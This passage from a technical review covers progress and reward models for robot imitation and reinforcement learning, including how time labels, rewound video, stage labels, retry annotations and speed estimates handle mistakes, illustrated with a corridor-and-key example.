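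VOC nevertheless works fairly well as a filter. Ma and colleagues ran a simulated robot that succeeded about half the time, and counted an episode as a success if its VOC was above 0.5. This was right 71% of the time, or 75% with one worked example, compared with 62% when they asked the vision-language model whether the robot had succeeded. Without shuffling the frames, successes and failures had similar scores. The method suits tasks with one natural order, and they warn that it may not suit repetitive ones such as wiping or stirring.

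VOC has a more basic flaw as a way to grade models, which is that it can score a model higher for ignoring the images. On the mistaken path in the corridor, a model that ignored the images and counted frames would score 1, while a model that knew the optimal value of every state would score about 0.86, because that value falls for four steps before it recovers.

In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) confirmed this on real robots. They tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos that include failures, retries and lost progress, with labels for what the robot had achieved at each moment. They calculated VOC on only the successful attempts, and correlated the predicted values, instead of their ranks, with time. A control that used only elapsed time had a VOC of 1.000, higher than every evaluator, even though it never detected a setback.

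They also measured how well each evaluator detected setbacks, using the F1 score, which is high only if a model detects most setbacks and raises few false alarms. None scored above 0.37. RoboReward-4B, a specialised reward model, had a VOC of 0.81 but an F1 score of 0.07. A high VOC is therefore weak evidence that a model would detect a dropped object.

The same benchmark also casts doubt on whether shuffling is still needed. With a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GVL had an F1 score of 0.24 on setbacks, while a fixed prompt with the frames in order had 0.31. The in-order version caught fewer setbacks (20% compared with 42%), but 69% of the setbacks it flagged were real, compared with 17% for GVL. The prompts also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shuffling. But it shows that a current model can receive frames in order without always estimating that progress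 rises throughout.

Researchers can also make it harder for a model to exploit elapsed time. *ProcVLM* (2026) still reports VOC, but it compares models on clips of 1 to 16 frames that cover about a second, and queries each clip separately and out of order. The model isn't given the clip's position in the recording, so it has to judge progress from what the clip shows.

### Rewinding videos to create setbacks

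A model that trains only on successful demonstrations with time labels never encounters a falling label. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, create falling labels by playing part of a video backwards. Their reward model receives the frames so far and a written instruction, and outputs a progress score $\hat r_t$. The basic training loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\hat r_t-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat r^{\,\text{other}}_t\big)^2 .$$

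The first sum is ordinary regression on time labels. In the second, $\hat r^{\,\text{other}}_t$ is the score for an unrelated video paired with the same instruction. Its target is zero at every frame, which penalises a model that ignores the instruction.

To rewind a video, the program picks a random frame *i*, discards everything after it, and appends a random number of the preceding frames in reverse order. The labels rise to *i*/*T* and then fall through (*i* − 1)/*T*, (*i* − 2)/*T* and so on. If the cut comes just after a robot has grasped a cup, the robot seems to grasp the cup and then let go.

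The network is a transformer, which normally receives a position code for every frame. It could learn to output rising scores from those codes alone, so Zhang and colleagues attach a position code only to the first frame.

Their experiments with parts of the design removed show that a good fit to time is a poor guide to how well a model ranks attempts. On the training demonstrations, the rank correlation between score and time was 1.00 both with and without rewinding. But when the model had to rank failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at new simulated tasks, the correlation with the correct ranking was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without. Giving every frame a position code raised the correlation with time on unseen demonstrations from 0.79 to 0.85, but lowered the correlation with the correct ranking from 0.82 to 0.71.

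The rewards also helped robots learn. On eight new simulated tasks, robots trained with ReWiND succeeded 79% of the time, about twice the rate achieved with the best competing reward model. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%, while practice with the competing model raised it from 8% to 10%. In all of these experiments, the robot also received a bonus when it succeeded, which came from a human supervisor in the real-world trials. In simulation, robots that practised with the bonus alone hardly ever succeeded, so the bonus can't explain the gain there.

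Rewinding is limited because it only revisits states along the demonstrated path. In the corridor example, playing the direct path backwards never shows someone standing at the locked door without the key. Liang and colleagues raise a related objection that real setbacks follow physics forwards in time, so a falling cup doesn't look like a reversed film of a cup being lifted.

### Stages instead of frame counts

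Time labels become noisier as tasks get longer, because demonstrators spend very different amounts of time on the same part. *SARM* (Chen, Yu et al., 2025) found that when people fold T-shirts, a fully flattened shirt can have a time label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, depending mostly on how long the flattening took. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the corridor table, where picking up the key gets 0.25 on one path and 0.625 on the other.

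SARM, which stands for stage-aware reward modelling, divides the task into stages. Annotators mark the first frame $s_k$ and last frame $e_k$ of each stage *k*. A program then calculates the average share of a recording that each stage takes up, $\bar\alpha_k$, and adds up the shares of all the earlier stages to get $P_{k-1}$. The label for a frame in stage *k* is

$$y_t=P_{k-1}+\bar\alpha_k\,\frac{t-s_k}{e_k-s_k}.$$

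Each stage therefore has the same starting score and the same ending score in every recording. In the corridor, fetching the key takes 2 of the 8 steps on the direct path and 10 of the 16 on the mistaken one. These shares average about 0.44, so picking up the key gets a score of 0.44 on both paths.

Within a stage, the label still rises with elapsed time. The mistaken path would get about 0.18 at the locked door and 0.35 back in cell 2, as though the detour had been steady progress towards the key. Chen and colleagues avoid such labels by excluding recordings that contain mistakes or lack the full sequence of stages from the reward model's training data. Stage labels correct for demonstrators who work at different speeds, but they don't teach the model what a mistake looks like. SARM relies on rewound video for that, as ReWiND does.

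Chen and colleagues tested the reward models on 36 robot attempts at folding a shirt, divided equally into successes, partial successes and failures. SARM classified 35 correctly and ReWiND 27. Without rewinding, SARM classified only 30 correctly and rated failures too highly. Its error on human demonstrations was slightly lower without rewinding (0.008 compared with 0.009), so, as with ReWiND, accuracy on successful demonstrations did not reveal the problem.

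Extending SARM takes a lot of work because each new task needs its own stage annotations. *SARM2* (2026) replaces the stages with 22 action primitives that many tasks share. Other recent work changes where the labels come from. *Event2Reward* (2026) keeps time labels to fix the overall scale, and teaches the model about local rises and falls with comparisons based on events in successful, suboptimal and failed attempts. *Yuheng* (2026) replaces elapsed time with labels for the meaning of each step, tied to reference images. According to Liang and colleagues, ReTVL and ARM use human annotations of retries or lost progress, and Robometer combines progress scores with comparisons between whole recordings.

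### Counting the steps that remain

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, train a value function to predict the number of steps left until success instead of the number taken. Each step has a reward of −1, and a person only has to record whether the attempt succeeded. They divide the targets by the length of the task's longest episode, which puts them between −1 and 0. Because every recording of a task has the same divisor, each step changes the target by the same amount in all of them. The value function is trained as a classifier over 201 bins, and its estimate is the average of the bin values, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

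This matters in the corridor, as an example with one recording of each path shows. The numbers here leave out the division to stay readable. Picking up the key has a label of −6 in both recordings. Cell 2 without the key has labels of −8, −16 and −8, which average −10.7, while cells 3 to 6 without the key all average −12. The value therefore drops with the first step towards the locked door, whereas the averaged time label rises from 0.17 to 0.25. With only the mistaken recording, the value was a flat −12 and the error was hidden, but adding one better recording makes it visible. Further good recordings make the drop larger because they pull the value of the start towards −8. If everyone in the data forgot the key in the same way, the error would stay hidden.

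Amin and colleagues use the values to calculate an advantage for each action, which measures how much better things went than expected over the next *N* steps:

$$A_t=\sum_{j=t}^{t+N-1} r_j+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t),$$

where $r_j$ is the reward at step *j* and $o_t$ is the observation at step *t*. Someone who progresses at exactly the expected pace has an advantage of zero, since the steps used up cancel the steps no longer needed. With *N* = 1 and the two corridor recordings, a first step towards the door has an advantage of −1 − 12 + 10.7 = −2.3, and a first step towards the key has one of −1 − 7 + 10.7 = +2.7.

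Their training method, RECAP, adds a short text to the robot's input that marks the recorded action as having a positive or negative advantage, depending on a threshold for the task. The robot learns from all the data, good and bad, and the text is set to positive when the robot is deployed. Corrections by human operators always count as positive, regardless of the calculated advantage. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but acknowledge that even experts vary in quality when they interrupt a robot halfway through a task.

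RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and cut failures by about half, compared with a version that had not yet learned from its own attempts. In a stricter test, where a T-shirt had to end up with its collar facing upwards, the robot succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts each. These results are for the whole system, including the extra practice, so they don't show how much of the gain came from counting remaining steps.

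### Turning progress into weights

A progress model can also be used for weighted imitation, in which a robot copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that seem to have helped. Ma and colleagues weighted each action by $\exp(\tau(v_{k+1}-v_k))$, where $v_{k+1}-v_k$ is the change in predicted value over that step and τ controls how much the change counts. They tested this on seven real tasks with ten trials each. It did better than unweighted imitation on four tasks, worse on two and the same on one. The two tasks where it did worse had the lowest VOC scores, 0.09 and 0.19, and Ma and colleagues blame a camera view that didn't show progress clearly enough.

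Chen and colleagues use a weight that cannot grow without limit. They divide the recording into chunks of Δ frames, and define the gain of chunk *i* as the change in the progress score φ from its start to its end:

$$\hat r_i=\phi(o_i^{\,t+\Delta})-\phi(o_i^{\,t}),\qquad \tilde w_i=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\hat r_i-(\mu-2\sigma)}{4\sigma},\,0,\,1\right).$$

Here μ is the running average of the gains, kept at or above zero, and σ is their standard deviation. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Clipping replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. A chunk with an average gain gets a weight of 0.5, one two standard deviations below average gets 0, and one two standard deviations above gets 1. The robot then minimises the weighted average of its copying errors.

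A second rule overrides the formula by giving full weight to any chunk whose gain exceeds a fixed threshold and no weight to any chunk with a negative gain. Suppose the average gain and the standard deviation are both 0.02. A chunk in which nothing changes, such as a pause, has a weight of 0.25, so the robot still learns a little from it. A movement that the progress model scores as slightly backwards, with a gain of −0.01, would have a weight of 0.125 under the formula, but the second rule sets it to zero, so the robot learns nothing from it.

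The weighting depends heavily on the quality of the progress model. If a model only reproduced the time labels, every chunk in a recording would have the same gain, Δ/*T*. The mistaken steps would get the same weight as the rest of the recording, and weighting would only favour short recordings over long ones.

Chen and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison with that limiting case. They had 200 hours of T-shirt folding, and trained one robot policy on just the 20 hours of demonstrations that took less than two minutes each. The others used the full 200 hours, either unweighted or with weights from a progress model. After the longer of two training runs, the successes out of 12 trials were:

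| Training data | Starting from a flat shirt | Starting from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations, unweighted | 1 | 0 |
| Short demonstrations only | 7 | 0 |
| All, weighted with ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| All, weighted with SARM | 10 | 8 |

Selecting demonstrations by duration made folding a flat shirt succeed more often than not, but it didn't help with crumpled shirts. Chen and colleagues suggest that such a filter can't emphasise demonstrations that require harder judgements, such as whether the shirt is flat enough to start folding. With 12 trials per cell, the difference between 6 and 7 successes means little, but the gap between SARM and the duration filter on crumpled shirts is too large to attribute to chance.

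Weighting also discards information, since a robot learns nothing from a chunk with a weight of zero. This is why Amin and colleagues chose to label bad actions instead of suppressing them. When they trained a robot on the same laundry data with exponential weights based on their value function, it folded shirts with a reasonable success rate but much more slowly than the one trained with RECAP.

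## What happens when a demonstration contains mistakes and retries?

Suppose a progress model is trained only on the corridor's mistaken path and takes only the current state as input. The demonstrator passes through cells 2 to 5 twice without the key, once on the way to the locked door and once on the way back. The time labels are 0 and 8/16 for cell 2, 1/16 and 7/16 for cell 3, 2/16 and 6/16 for cell 4, and 3/16 and 5/16 for cell 5. Each pair averages 4/16, which is also the label for the single visit to cell 6. The model therefore gives all five cells the same score, although their true values run from −8 to −12.

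The scores are equal only because the demonstrator walked both ways at the same speed. If they had walked back from the door twice as fast, the averages would rise all the way to cell 6, and the locked door would look like the best of the five cells.

Many progress models take several recent frames as input, which removes the averaging but makes the error worse. A model that can tell walking right from walking left can match every label, so it learns to score the wrong walk as progress, with the score rising from 0 to 4/16 on the way to the door and from 4/16 to 8/16 on the way back.

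Discarding every recording that contains a mistake would avoid this problem, but it would also discard the recoveries, leaving the robot with no example of what to do after it drops something. Several research groups therefore kept the flawed recordings in 2026 and changed the labels.

### Comparing the moments around a retry

Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, ask annotators to mark one frame per retry, the one where the correction starts. They chose this frame because people agree on it more closely than on when the mistake began or when the recovery was complete. When three annotators marked the same events, their times for the start of the correction differed by 0.19 seconds on average, compared with 0.51 for the start of the mistake and 0.66 for the end of the recovery. Marking a recording took less than a minute on average.

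Their method, ReTVL (short for retry-supervised value learning), works at five frames per second and treats the 12 frames on either side of the mark differently from the rest. It drops the time labels there and compares pairs of moments instead. Whichever moment lies closer to the mark should have the lower value, so values should fall before the correction and rebound after it. If $V_+$ is the model's value for the moment that should score higher and $V_-$ its value for the other, the loss for the pair is

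$$-\,e^{-d/6}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{V_+-V_-}{0.1}\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and *d* is the distance in frames from the higher-valued moment to the mark. Before weighting, two equal values cost 0.69, a gap of 0.1 in the right direction costs 0.31, and a gap of 0.3 costs 0.05, so the model gains little by exaggerating the fall. The weight shrinks from 0.72 at two frames from the mark to 0.14 at twelve, because the mark is less informative about distant frames. Everywhere else ReTVL keeps the time labels, and it sets the last frame of a failed recording to zero.

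If the annotator marks the corridor recording at step 4, when the demonstrator turns round, the required order matches the true values. In general, this match depends on how long the mistake lasts. If it lasts less than the 2.4 seconds before the mark, the model learns to predict a decline in frames where the demonstration was still going well. The early part of a longer mistake keeps its rising time labels.

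Qin and colleagues tested ReTVL on one robot arm with four tasks: picking up a spoon, stacking blocks, folding a towel, and putting an object in a drawer. For each task they trained on 30 annotated recordings and tested on 20 others. They compared it with Robometer, TOPReward, and their own version of RECAP's value function, which counts the steps remaining. TOPReward's score is the probability that a vision-language model assigns to "true" when asked whether the task is complete.

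| Model | VOC on clean successes | Retries with higher value just before | Retries with higher value just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 0.329 | 0.917 |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 0.086 | 0.828 |
| RECAP value function | 0.985 | 0.296 | 0.854 |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 0.740 | 0.967 |

The last two columns compare the value at the mark with the average over the second before it and the second after it, respectively. A score that only rises would get 0 in the first of these and 1 in the other, while random scores would get about 0.5 in both. Robometer's score therefore behaves much like elapsed time around a retry, and the other two baselines also do worse than chance at detecting deterioration. VOC could not have revealed this, because Qin and colleagues measured it only on clean successes, where no score should fall.

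The comparison favours ReTVL, since it was the only model with training data about retries. A fairer comparison is with a variant that used the same annotations but learned by regression from a time-label curve with hand-made dips. It had a VOC of 0.994 and rated the moments before a retry higher 48.6% of the time. So the annotations brought the model roughly to chance level, and comparing pairs accounted for the rest of the improvement. Qin and colleagues suspect that the variant fitted the numerical pattern of the dips without learning what a mistake looks like.

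They then used the values for weighted imitation on a separate set of 80 to 200 recordings per task. Success averaged over the four tasks was 41% with plain imitation, 63% with weights from the RECAP value function and 80% with weights from ReTVL. ReTVL beat RECAP on every task, by three or four successes in 20 trials. That margin is small on any one task, but the combined difference, 64 successes in 80 trials against 50, is less likely to be luck. The weights suggest that ReTVL did better because it gave mistakes a low weight without doing the same to everything near a retry. Actions that annotators had identified as mistakes got an average weight of 0.54 from RECAP and 0.11 from ReTVL, while the corrections that followed got 0.44 from RECAP and 0.64 from ReTVL.

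ReTVL assumes that every marked correction works. Suppose a robot drops a block, picks it up crookedly and drops it again. A mark at the first correction would require the value to rise afterwards, although the robot gained nothing. If the second correction started less than 4.8 seconds after the first, the windows around their marks would overlap, and the method would require values in the overlap to both rise and fall. Qin and colleagues tell annotators not to mark failed corrections or long detours, such as picking up the wrong object. The forgotten key is a detour of this kind, so it would go unmarked. But an unmarked error has no window around it, so its time labels keep rising.

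*Event2Reward* does not need the correction to work. Its annotators distinguish a stall, a loss of progress followed by recovery, a lack of further progress before the recording ends, and a loss that the robot never makes good. Only the loss followed by recovery requires a recovered state to compare with. If $p_t$ is the model's score for a moment during such a loss, and $p_a$ and $p_r$ are its scores before the loss and after the recovery, the penalty is

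$$\big[\,p_t-\min(p_a,p_r)+m\,\big]_+^2 ,$$

where $[z]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The penalty disappears once the moment scores lower than both of the others by the margin *m*. Unlike ReTVL's loss, it does not require a steady decline before the correction or a steady rise after it.

Under the annotation rules, a failed grasp counts as a loss only if the robot already had hold of the object. By that standard, the walk to the locked door would probably count as a stall, because the demonstrator had no key to lose. That label would stop the score from rising, but it would not teach the model that the door is four steps worse than the start.

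*Event2Reward* shows in controlled experiments that knowing when progress was lost helps. On four simulated tasks, robots rewarded by a model trained only on time labels succeeded 19.6% of the time, averaged over the course of training. Adding comparisons between whole recordings barely changed the success rate (19.4%), but adding comparisons between moments from the same extra recordings raised it to 36.7%. The time labels were still necessary. A model that continued training on the comparisons alone ordered moments correctly slightly more often, but its scores varied by only 0.002 within a recording, too little to be a useful reward. Even the combined model still missed many setbacks, getting only 54% of the orderings right in held-out recordings with a permanent loss.

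### How far should the score fall?

Comparisons rank moments by progress but don't measure how much progress a mistake undoes. *ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that amount from the direction of progress in short intervals. Annotators label each interval as progressing (+1), regressing (−1) or stagnant (0), and a model learns to predict these labels. A program then adds up the predictions, working back from a progress of 1 at the end of a successful recording. Annotators labelled 250 samples this way in an eight-hour shift, compared with 100 when they had to mark the boundaries between stages.

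On the mistaken path, the first four steps are labelled −1 and the other twelve +1. If each label is worth 1/8, the totals reproduce the true values exactly, apart from scale. Under Mao and colleagues' weighting rule, a version of SARM's, the four wrong steps would have a weight of 0.07 and the rest 0.64. However, the annotator must know what the task requires. Someone who didn't know the door was locked would label the first four steps as progressing. The labels therefore supply part of the objective that the behaviour alone doesn't reveal.

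The totals are exact because every step in the corridor changes the value by the same amount. Suppose the demonstrator is in cell 4 with the key, two steps from the door, when the key falls through a grating and slides back to cell 0. The value drops from −2 to −10 at once, but the label for that moment is only −1. Eight steps later the demonstrator is back in cell 4 with the key, and the running total is 7/8 higher than before the accident, although the situation is the same. Something similar happens when a robot drops an object, which falls in a fraction of a second but takes much longer to retrieve.

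Wang and colleagues calculate the fall from how long the error lasts. They give each stage of the task a fixed share of progress, as SARM does, and let progress rise evenly within a stage until an annotated error begins. If progress stands at *v* when the error begins, had been rising by α per frame, and the error lasts *L* frames, then progress falls by

$$\beta=\min\!\left(\alpha,\frac{v}{L}\right)$$

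per frame during the error. Afterwards it rises at whatever constant rate will complete the stage on time. An error thus undoes work at the speed at which the robot had been doing it, and the term *v*/*L* stops progress from going below zero. A slip that lasts five frames costs at most five frames' worth of progress, whatever it broke.

Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, use a reset instead. For a task with *K* subtasks, progress is $(k+p)/K$, where *k* is the number of subtasks completed and *p* is progress on the current one. A physical failure resets *p* to zero, and clumsy execution without a failure, such as misaligning a screw while still holding it, advances *p* at a twentieth of the normal speed. In one recording, a robot makes the same sort of mistake as the demonstrator who forgets the key. After finishing six of the nine subtasks of a model aeroplane, it drops a screw.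 It fetches the drill anyway, brings it to the empty hole, puts it back, and only then returns for the screw. The progress target stays at 6/9 for the full 19 seconds. Cao and colleagues point out that adding up directions would have left progress close to where it was before the screw fell.

The corridor shows how these rules differ. The table assumes that annotators mark the four steps to the locked door as the error, and that fetching the key and opening the door are separate stages. The true values are rescaled so that the start is 0 and success is 1.

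| Moment on the mistaken path | True value, rescaled | Time label | Directions added up | Fall set by duration | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, cell 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Locked door, no key | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Back in cell 2, no key | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Key in hand | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Door open | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rules never give a score below 0, so they don't penalize a mistake made at the very beginning. Both also reward the walk back, so cell 2 scores higher on the second visit than on the first. Annotators could prevent this by counting the walk back as part of the error, but Qin and colleagues' annotators disagreed most about where a recovery ends. The reset also assumes, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, that completed subtasks stay completed. If the demonstrator lost the key after picking it up, progress could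 not drop below 0.5.

The results for robots are encouraging, though they rarely show the effect of the labels alone. Mao and colleagues report results for one task in which a robot takes a towel from a pile, folds it and puts it in a box. The success rate was 62.1% for plain imitation, 78.5% with weights from SARM and 99.4% with their full method. Using their progress model with SARM's weighting rule gave 92.3%. Their model differs from SARM's in its network as well as its labels, so the labels' share of the 13.8-point gain over SARM is unknown.

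The remaining 7.1 points came from multiplying each gain in progress by the recording's length relative to the average, to keep the steep progress curves of short recordings from dominating. With an average length of 12 steps, a correct step on the 16-step path would get twice the gain of the same step on the direct path. Mao and colleagues want recoveries to have priority, and the adjustment achieves this in the corridor. But it would also favour a recording that was long only because of a pause.

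Wang and colleagues trained a progress model, REMORA, on progress targets that can fall, and compared it with SARM on ReSTEP, their dataset of 3,156 robot episodes. On the parcel-handling task, REMORA's average error was 0.011 and SARM's was 0.018. This difference is almost no evidence about how the models handle mistakes, because the entire parcel collection contains only 18 error intervals, totalling 461 frames (about 15 seconds of video), and only one of its 196 test episodes includes a mistake.

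Their other task, scanning and storing medicine bottles, has 400 error intervals covering 22,002 frames, and 25 of its 120 test episodes include a mistake. The two models' average errors were nearly equal, at 0.033 for REMORA and 0.035 for SARM, and SARM's scores agreed better with the correct order of moments (a rank correlation of 0.978 compared with 0.959). Mistakes take up only about 3% of the annotated frames, so these averages mostly describe smooth execution. Wang and colleagues also trained SARM on the falling targets, so the experiment compares two models and doesn't test the targets. Qin and colleagues' variant with hand-made dips gives some reason to doubt such targets, although it learned from only about 20 recordings with retries per task, while the bottle data offered about 220 training episodes with mistakes.

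The way REMORA chooses its progress estimate does seem to help with mistakes. It predicts a probability for each of 201 levels of progress, then chooses the peak closest to its previous estimate. If a scene could equally be from an early stage or a late one, this avoids an estimate in between that fits neither. Replacing this rule with the median of the same probabilities nearly doubled the error on bottles, from 0.033 to 0.060, but made almost no difference on parcels.

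Cao and colleagues tested their targets more directly by training the same model, Robometer, on its original targets and on theirs. They counted how often the score dipped within three seconds of an annotated failure and later recovered. Their targets raised this from 60% to 70% of failures on the aeroplane, and from 49% to 85% on a model car. They warn that random scores often pass this test, with probability $k/(k+2)$ when the window contains *k* scores. At about one score per second that is roughly 60%, so the original targets did no better than noise. Their second measure, which is harder to pass by chance, is how often a well-executed moment scores higher than a badly executed one from the same subtask. Guessing would achieve 50%, and their targets raised the rate from 64% to 84% on the aeroplane and from 76% to 87% on the car.

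Weighting by progress scores improved imitation on each assembly task from five successes in 12 trials to seven. In a second round, in which every newly collected attempt had succeeded, weighting raised the aeroplane result from six to nine and the car result from five to eight. A difference of two or three successes is weak evidence on its own, but weighting helped in all four comparisons. The second round suggests that even successful recordings contain actions worth ignoring.

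### Finding mistakes without annotations

Annotators are unnecessary if a model can learn what efficient execution looks like and notice departures from it. Yu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *WARP-RM*, take clips from successful demonstrations and play them at varying speeds, sometimes backwards. For the frame shown at position *j* in a clip, the training target is

$$y_j=\frac{i_j-i_0}{C},$$

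where $i_j$ is the frame's number in the original recording, $i_0$ is the number of the clip's first frame, and *C* is the number of original frames that a clip covers at normal speed. A clip played at one and a half times normal speed ends at 1.5, and one played backwards at normal speed ends at −1. When the model later sees an unaltered recording, the change in its predictions from frame to frame indicates how fast the task is advancing. A speed of 1 matches the training demonstrations, 0 means that the task has stalled, and a negative speed means that it is going backwards.

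Predicting speed avoids having to decide how complete the task is at any given moment. In the corridor, when the direct path is played backwards, the demonstrator walks right without the key, from beside cell 0 to cell 2, and the target labels this as going backwards. A model that generalised this to cells 3 to 6 would also classify walking to the locked door without the key as going backwards, even though no clip showed it. But if the key were hidden in a pocket, the demonstrator would look the same walking right with or without it. The forward clips contain six rightward steps with the key, so the model could classify the mistake as progress unless the clip also showed whether the demonstrator had fetched the key.

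The approach assumes that the training demonstrations are efficient. Yu and colleagues trained the model for T-shirt folding on the 1,950 shortest demonstrations, all under a minute long. They checked its estimates against mistakes that other annotators had marked. In 23 of 24 cases, the model estimated a lower speed during the mistake than during an equally long stretch of productive work in the same recording.

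They used the estimates to decide which one-second pieces of a demonstration a robot should imitate. With demonstrations of up to 60 seconds, plain imitation folded a crumpled shirt successfully in 20 out of 20 trials. Adding demonstrations of up to 90 seconds reduced this to 2, and adding those of up to 120 seconds reduced it to 0. With selection and weighting by speed, the robot succeeded in 20, 19 and 14 trials on the same three sets of demonstrations. Plain imitation got worse with more data because the robot learned to fumble and often repeated small adjustments until time ran out.

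Most of this benefit came from removing actions that moved forward slowly. When Yu and colleagues discarded only the pieces that made no progress or went backwards, 97% of the data remained and the robot succeeded 3 times out of 20. When they kept only the pieces that advanced faster than the reference pace, about a third of the data, it succeeded 19 times. The method therefore relies mainly on the assumption that slow actions are bad. That is reasonable for hesitation, but a careful correction may also be slow, and Yu and colleagues say their annotated sample does not establish that useful recoveries survive the selection.

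A larger test in simulation shows that the benefit depends on which data is kept, not just on keeping less of it. Robots had to put six bottles in a bin, and each selection method kept 31.5% of the data. Random selection averaged 3.77 bottles per scene, slightly fewer than the 3.89 with all the data, while selection by estimated speed averaged 4.53. DemInf, which selects whole episodes instead of pieces, reached 4.33, so judging each second separately helped modestly. ReWiND, which relies on time labels and rewound video, reached 3.78, about the same as random selection.

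Like ReWiND's rewound videos, the backwards clips may not resemble real setbacks, and Yu and colleagues recommend checking this on each new task.

### Going back to an earlier step

Another option is to replace the single progress score with a record of which step the task has reached. In *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a language model divides a task into steps and writes a reward function for each. Only the current step's reward is active, and the next becomes active only when a vision-language model judges from camera images that the current step is complete.

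With "fetch the key" as the first step and a reward for getting closer to the key, each move towards the locked door would lose reward. The list of steps puts the key first, and the language model wrote that list from a description of the task. RoboStep handles the mistake correctly because it doesn't have to infer the objective from a demonstration. Cao and colleagues' progress model also receives its list of subtasks in advance, but it learns from recordings how to judge progress within each subtask.

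Representing the current step explicitly lets a robot return to an earlier one after a setback. Zhang and colleagues trained robots in simulation without any setbacks, then disrupted four tasks during testing. When the vision-language model could move the robot back to an earlier step, the robot completed the task 76.0% of the time, close to the 76.5% it achieved with perfect information about the step. Without this rollback, it completed the task 1.5% of the time. The robots had never practised recovering, but they could do it by repeating a step they already knew. This should work when a setback returns the task to a familiar state, but not when it creates a new one, such as when a part breaks.

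Accepting an incomplete step does more harm than rejecting a completed one. When Zhang and colleagues simulated a judge that accepted incomplete steps 30% of the time, success fell from 94.0% to 21.8%. When the judge instead rejected completed steps 30% of the time, success fell only to 66.0%, because the robot could try again. Across 75 simulated tasks, robots trained with RoboStep succeeded 49.0% of the time, compared with 11.8% for the best of five models that score progress from images. That gap exaggerates the advantage of tracking steps, because RoboStep's rewards within each step also used information about the simulation's state that the image-based models did not receive.

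Language models face a similar problem when they learn from solutions that omit every dead end. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) have a model attempt problems while an exact checker identifies the branches that fail. They then train the model to return from a failed branch to the point where it diverged from a workable solution. The failed steps appear as context, and the model learns to produce the retreat, much as ReTVL's weights suppress a mistake and keep the correction. In one task, the model must find its way through a graph while seeing only the moves available from its current position, so a legal move may lead to a dead end several steps later. Training with failed branches raised the share of these problems solved by 72.7 percentage points compared with training on correct solutions alone. The gains were smaller where the model could see the whole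 problem from the start, at 17 to 18 points on small Sudoku puzzles and 13 on a block-stacking task. The paper also cites earlier findings that the value of backtracking depends strongly on the structure of the task and on the training data. The method needs a checker that recognises every failure, which is easy to write for Sudoku but much harder for a task like folding a towel.

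## What happens when a demonstrator must step back in order to advance?

The direct path through the corridor begins with two steps away from the door. These steps raise the true value, but an observer may mistake them for a loss of progress, depending largely on what the observer can see.

### The hidden key

Suppose a progress model learns from the direct path with time labels, and its only input is the demonstrator's position. The path visits cell 2 at steps 0 and 4, cell 1 at steps 1 and 3, and cell 0 at step 2. The labels are 0 and 4/8 for cell 2, 1/8 and 3/8 for cell 1, and 2/8 for cell 0, so all three cells average 0.25, and fetching the key doesn't raise the score. The path visits the other cells once each, and their scores rise from 0.625 in cell 3 to 1 at the door. A robot that tried to raise its score would walk straight to the door and get the full score without the key.

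If the model also sees whether the demonstrator holds the key, the two visits to cell 2 become different inputs, with labels of 0 and 0.5. These labels match the rescaled true values, so the model lacked only the information to use them, whereas in the case of the forgotten key the labels themselves were wrong.

Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version of the hidden-key problem in *Rethink Before You Execute*. They had built a progress monitor that helps a robot decide when to discard its planned actions and plan again. To find out where time labels fail, they took recordings of a robot fetching drinks, added a reversed copy to the end of each, and labelled the frames by time as usual. Each frame then appears twice, with labels that add up to 1, such as 0.1 and 0.9. The monitor had worked normally on the original recordings, but its estimates now had no correlation with the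 labels.

With images alone, the monitor's best possible prediction would have been 0.5 at every step. But it also received the step number, so it could have fitted the labels by counting steps. Ye and colleagues take its failure to do so as evidence that its estimates on ordinary tasks come from the scene rather than a step count. That is plausible, but a failed training run would look much the same, and they tried this on only one task.

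They conclude that time labels are valid exactly when progress rises throughout and no two moments look alike. The direct path with a hidden key fails because some of its moments look alike, even though progress rises throughout. Filming the mistaken path with a clock in view makes every moment look different, but the labels are still invalid because progress does not rise throughout. For repetitive tasks, they suggest labelling each phase separately from 0 to 1. In the corridor, the phases would be before and after the demonstrator picks up the key, so the model would still have to see the key or remember the demonstrator picking it up.

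### Rewarding changes in progress

A robot that learns by trial and error often gets an extra reward whenever its progress score rises. The standard way to do this is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. A potential function φ assigns a number to each state, and a move from state *s* to state *s*′ earns an additional

$$\gamma\,\phi(s')-\phi(s).$$

When we add up these rewards over an attempt of *N* steps, discounting each one, the potentials in between cancel and leave $\gamma^{N}\phi(s_N)-\phi(s_0)$, so the total depends only on the number of steps and the first and last states.

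We can test this with a deliberately bad potential, the cell number, which ignores the key. Without discounting, the direct path loses 2 on the way to the key and gains 6 on the way to the door, for a total of 4. The mistaken path gains 4, loses 6 and then gains 6, also for a total of 4. With a penalty of 1 per step, the totals are −4 for the direct path and −12 for the mistaken one. The direct path's total is 8 higher, the same difference as without shaping.

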